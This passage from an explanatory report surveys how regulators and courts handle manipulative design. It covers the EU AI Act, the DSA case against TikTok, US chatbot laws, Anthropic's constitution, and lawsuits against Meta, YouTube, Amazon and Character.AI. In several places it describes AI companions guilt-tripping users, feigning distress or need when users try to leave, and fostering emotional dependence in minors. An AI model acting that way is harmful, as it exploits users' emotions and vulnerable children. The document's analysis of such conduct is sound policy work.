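Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, which can make a chatbot agreeable and affectionate. This gap matters less than it may seem, because a provider could still break the rule if the finished chatbot behaved in a prohibited way. But an inspector would have no explicit basis in the article for objecting to the reward used in training.

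The rule on memory is far easier to check. By default, chatbots couldn't reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety. A tester could mention a pet rabbit on Monday and ask about it on Tuesday. The safety exception is there because a chatbot could miss a serious warning if it didn't retain a child's mention of suicidal thoughts from the day before. But the exception also requires the company to keep at least some sensitive conversations, and a company could interpret "safety" broadly. The rule would also make chatbots less useful as tutors, since they couldn't keep track of which fractions a pupil found hard.

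### Rules in the United States

The US has no general federal ban on manipulative design. The FTC relies mainly on its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices and on an online subscription law that requires clear terms, consent and a simple way to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. An appeals court had struck down a broader FTC rule on cancelling subscriptions in July 2025 on procedural grounds.

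These powers work best when people have lost money. Under the FTC's policy on unfairness, emotional effects alone usually don't count as a substantial injury, so an AI companion that makes people feel guilty for leaving would be a difficult case unless it also misled them or cost them money.

State laws deal with companion chatbots more directly. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) lists statutes in California, New York and Connecticut, and notes that California's SB 243 lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator. That law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. New York also requires a crisis procedure and regular reminders.

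A reminder every three hours wouldn't stop a chatbot from pleading with someone to stay ten minutes into a conversation. An early version of California's SB 243 would also have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, like those of slot machines, but legislators removed that ban.

Washington State's HB 2225 comes closer to naming specific designs. For minors, it targets "manipulative engagement techniques", including simulated distress, loneliness or guilt when a user tries to end a conversation. De Freitas and his co-authors recorded almost exactly this behaviour, and an inspector could say goodbye several hundred times to test for it in the same way.

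US Representative Becca Balint introduced an Addictive Design Act in July 2026 that would keep minors away from chatbots with certain features. These include typing bubbles, avatars, the use of personal information from previous conversations, and conversations that can last more than two hours, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). Companies could face civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each minor affected. Inspectors could check for these features in minutes, but typing bubbles probably do little harm, and a company could remove every listed feature and still let its chatbot plead with users to stay.

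### A developer's own rule

Some developers publish their own rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It permits appeals to emotion or self-interest if they are accurate and relevant, and prohibits techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Companies that build products on Claude can change much of its behaviour but may not turn it against their users, for example through false urgency or threats.

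The rule targets techniques and has no harm threshold, so it is wider than Article 5 of the AI Act. It would cover the companion's false claim to need its user even if the user left at once. The constitution also includes a rule of thumb that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them. This tests for covert influence, so it would miss an open guilt trip, although the ban on exploiting emotions should cover that.

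An auditor can check compliance with such a rule by counting manipulative cues in a model's replies, but someone has to judge whether an emotional appeal was "accurate and relevant". The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company can rewrite it at any time. No regulator approved it or is responsible for enforcing it. In the US, however, the FTC can treat a company's false claims about its product as deceptive, so a developer that published a rule against manipulation and knowingly ignored it could face legal action.

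## What evidence have regulators and courts relied on?

The best-developed cases about harmful design rest on laws other than a ban on manipulation. The European Commission has used the Digital Services Act's duty to assess and reduce risks, a Los Angeles jury applied ordinary negligence law, and the FTC relied mainly on a law about online subscriptions. The evidence needed differs greatly between these cases.

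### TikTok's risk assessment

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. A preliminary finding sets out the case against a company, which can then read the Commission's file and reply before any decision. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), TikTok hadn't properly assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing or done enough to reduce the risk.

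TikTok allegedly disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as minors using the app at night. These signs are ambiguous, but the Commission doesn't have to prove that any particular user was addicted. TikTok has a duty to investigate the risk, so ignoring an obvious warning sign can itself be a breach. If TikTok had studied night-time use and found good reasons to think it harmless, the figures on it might have helped the company's defence.

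The Commission also thought TikTok's remedies were weak. Users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks (including at night) and changing the recommender.

Its evidence included TikTok's own risk reports, internal data and documents, the company's answers to formal questions, published research, and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. The claim that constant new content puts users' brains into "autopilot mode" is probably the easiest to challenge, because research has not yet isolated the effects of infinite scroll or autoplay. The criticism of screen-time tools is easier to check, since TikTok can measure whether people stop watching after they see a reminder.

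TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*. The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

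On 6 November, the European Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes". In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act*, it objected that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more TikTok recommends similar ones, even when they concern sadness, isolation or body image. Both findings are still preliminary, so TikTok has not had to pay a fine or redesign its feed because of them.

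### Yearly assessments and audits

The TikTok findings are based on Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which requires a diligent assessment of risks, and Article 35, which requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Isola notes that the findings also matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

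Each very large platform must carry out the assessment at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. The assessment must cover harm to minors and to people's mental wellbeing, and how the platform's recommender contributes to the risks. The platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years, so investigators can compare the company's conclusions with what it knew.

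The duty to assess a feature before launch has already had some effect. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users with points for watching videos. TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without first submitting an assessment. The company withdrew the rewards programme and, in August 2024, made a binding commitment not to bring it back to the EU. The Commission did not have to show that the points had made anyone watch compulsively.

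Article 37 also requires a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same subject in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If any opinion is negative or positive with comments, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

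An audit of this kind checks whether a company complies with the law, and it may reveal little about how a recommender affects people. An auditor could confirm that a company had a careful procedure for assessing its feed without testing the feed on anyone. Platforms may also remove confidential information from the published audit reports.

When the Commission described its evidence for the February finding, it mentioned TikTok's own risk reports but not these audits. That makes sense, because an incomplete risk assessment is direct evidence of a breach of Article 34, whereas an auditor's opinion is a judgement that the Commission would still have to check.

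### The Los Angeles verdict

An American jury had to decide whether design had harmed a particular person, a question the Commission could avoid. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old Californian called Kaley, or K.G.M. in court papers. She started using YouTube at 6 and was on Instagram by 11, two years below its minimum age. She said compulsive use had worsened her mental health and that she had developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

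Kaley's lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. They focused on design because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she saw, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial*.

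Meta's internal documents were a large part of the plaintiff's case. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million in social media addiction trial* (2026). Jurors also saw a message in which an Instagram employee wrote "We're basically pushers", according to the law firm Barclay Damon's podcast *The Kaley G. M. Social Media Trial* (2026). The Daily Journal describes an early YouTube goal of raising daily watch time to over a billion hours.

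These documents vary in strength as evidence. Any video company might set a watch-time target, and the "pushers" message is one employee's opinion. The comparison of 11-year-olds is stronger evidence because it shows that Meta had information about the habits of children it claimed not to allow.

The jury's decision was narrower than some headlines suggested. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube contained seven questions, including whether the company had been negligent in designing or operating the platform, whether that negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley, and whether the company had failed to give an adequate warning. The jury answered yes to all seven. None used the word "addiction", so jurors didn't have to decide whether social media addiction is a recognised disorder. They also didn't have to find that YouTube knew of the danger, only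 that it should reasonably have known.

In a civil case like this, a plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, holding Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. It then added $3 million in punitive damages after finding malice, oppression or fraud, which California law requires plaintiffs to prove by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence.

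### Would she have been ill anyway?

Meta's main defence was that Kaley's problems had other causes. Its lawyers pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. A spokesperson said the jury only had to decide whether she would have had these struggles without Instagram, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History*.

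That is a comparison with a "no app" baseline, which nobody could observe. It also leaves out part of Kaley's claim. Someone might have been depressed without Instagram, but less severely, and Kaley had to show only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm.

Studies of large groups rarely settle what happened to one person. Suppose 10% of teenagers would become depressed without an app and 15% do with it. If the app never prevents depression, its share of the cases among users is:

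share caused by the app = (0.15 − 0.10) ÷ 0.15 = 33%

Any one depressed user would therefore probably have become depressed anyway. The app would have to double the rate to 20% to account for half the cases among users, and some American courts have looked for such a doubling in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. This calculation doesn't count people whose depression the app made worse, so it could understate the harm. But it shows why Kaley's lawyers needed evidence specific to her. She testified, for instance, that she would run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received.

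YouTube relied on usage data, saying that Kaley had watched YouTube Shorts, its infinite-scroll feed of short videos, for an average of about a minute a day since the feature began. This is good evidence against blaming Shorts. But the figure doesn't cover the effect of autoplay on longer videos, or her use of YouTube as a young child, since Shorts launched in 2020, when she was about 14.

In June 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found "substantial evidence" that the design features had harmed Kaley regardless of what Kaley viewed. The test was whether the evidence was enough to support the jury's decision, not whether the judge would have reached the same verdict. Meta and Google filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing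 jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta argues that the plaintiff's case is an attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment, so a higher court could reverse the verdict without deciding whether Instagram harmed Kaley.

Design and content may be hard to keep separate on appeal, because infinite scroll would keep few people watching if every video were dull, and a notification is more tempting when it concerns a friend. Kuhl answered that the features could produce compulsive use regardless of the particular content. That is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment that varies the features and the content separately.

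### Settlements leave the evidence untested

Kaley's case was a test for thousands of others, but later cases have mostly ended without a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with two more teenagers. Meta settled with both, and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused depression* (2026).

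The largest settlement came in August, about a week into the federal trial of a case brought by US states. Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion and to introduce a hard cap on minors' daily use, enforced pauses and a ban on push notifications during weekday school hours (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen social media addiction*). Those changes go well beyond the damages in Kaley's case, but a settlement isn't a finding that the features caused harm. A company may settle because it expects to lose or wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. The judge had indicated in June that the states could use Meta's internal documents, which may have made a trial less attractive to the company (Daily Journal, 2026, *Meta loses bid to exclude internal evidence before August trial*).

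### Amazon's checkout

The FTC's case over Amazon Prime shows how much easier proof is when a law specifies what an interface must do. The agency sued in June 2023 over how Amazon signed people up and let them cancel. It alleged that cancelling took four pages, six clicks and 15 options, and that Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war.

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, the US federal law on online subscriptions, requires a company to disclose its terms before it takes billing details. On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled without a trial that Amazon had broken this rule with Prime. A US judge can do this only if there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. The evidence for this part of the case was mostly the order in which information appeared on the screen, so proving it did not require a theory of compulsion or a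 control group.

A jury still had to decide whether customers had truly consented and whether cancelling was simple. On these questions, the FTC planned to use internal documents, including one that described steering people into unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". It also alleged that managers had slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because those changes hurt revenue. Such documents also mattered for civil penalties, which the FTC can obtain only if it shows that a company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rules.

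Amazon said it had always followed the law and that signing up and cancelling were clear and simple. It settled a few days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing, so the jury never decided whether the "Iliad" cancellation process had trapped anyone. The $2.5 billion settlement included a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. Amazon also had to add a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling as easy as signing up.

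### A chatbot case that ended before trial

Courts have had less chance to examine evidence about chatbots. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app's design had drawn him into an emotionally dependent relationship with a chatbot, and her complaint quoted his conversations with it. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

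In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and she accepted that the app could count as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design. The ruling was legally important, but it did not assess the strength of the evidence, because a judge must assume at that point that the facts in the complaint are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the conversations had contributed to his death.

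Conversation logs would probably be central to any similar trial. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that outsiders can study a social media feed by collecting what it shows, whereas only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. A bereaved family may have one person's logs, but only the company can check whether the chatbot treated thousands of other users the same way.

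### Which evidence carried the most weight?

Internal documents have been the most useful evidence of what companies knew and wanted. They were used in the TikTok, Los Angeles and Amazon cases, and Meta tried to keep them out of the states' trial. They are much weaker evidence of causation, since an employee who calls a product addictive may be exaggerating or wrong. Companies could also respond by writing less down. A duty to keep risk assessments makes this harder, but doesn't guarantee that anyone investigates the right risk.

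Expert witnesses have to apply general research to a particular case, and jurors may struggle to judge their testimony. Kaley's lawyers called a marketing expert, John Chandler, who cited a study estimating that Instagram earned nearly $5 billion in a year from adverts shown to users under 17. Meta replied that none of the study's five authors had experience modelling advertising revenue, according to MLex. This dispute concerned only Meta's motive for attracting teenagers. A dispute over what caused someone's depression is harder for a jury to assess, because the experts must estimate how that person would have fared without the app.

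Experiments would be the best evidence of a feature's effect, but they have had a smaller role, probably because companies run most of the relevant ones. For example, according to passages of Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok that became public in 2024, the company tested a time-limit tool for teenagers and found that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. This is strong evidence that the tool did little to reduce use, though it doesn't show how much of the remaining time the teenagers wanted to spend. The European Commission can demand results like these under the Digital Services Act, while private plaintiffs usually have to obtain them through the courts.

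Outside audits have mostly supported cases built on other evidence. Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that the Commission's November finding closely resembles two Amnesty International studies of how TikTok draws children towards depressive and suicidal content. The resemblance doesn't prove that the Commission relied on those studies. Audits suit this allegation well because automated accounts can show directly whether watching sad videos leads TikTok to recommend more of them.

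Outside researchers had a more direct role in New Mexico, where a jury in March 2026 ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. In *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026), New York University's cybersecurity centre (NYU CCS) credits one of its directors and an affiliated research group with providing critical evidence. The centre has an interest in saying so, and the verdict alone can't show how much weight jurors gave its work. The claim is still plausible, because the state had to prove that Meta misled consumers. If a company tells parents that its app is safe for children, outside researchers can test that statement without establishing what the app did to any one child's mental health.
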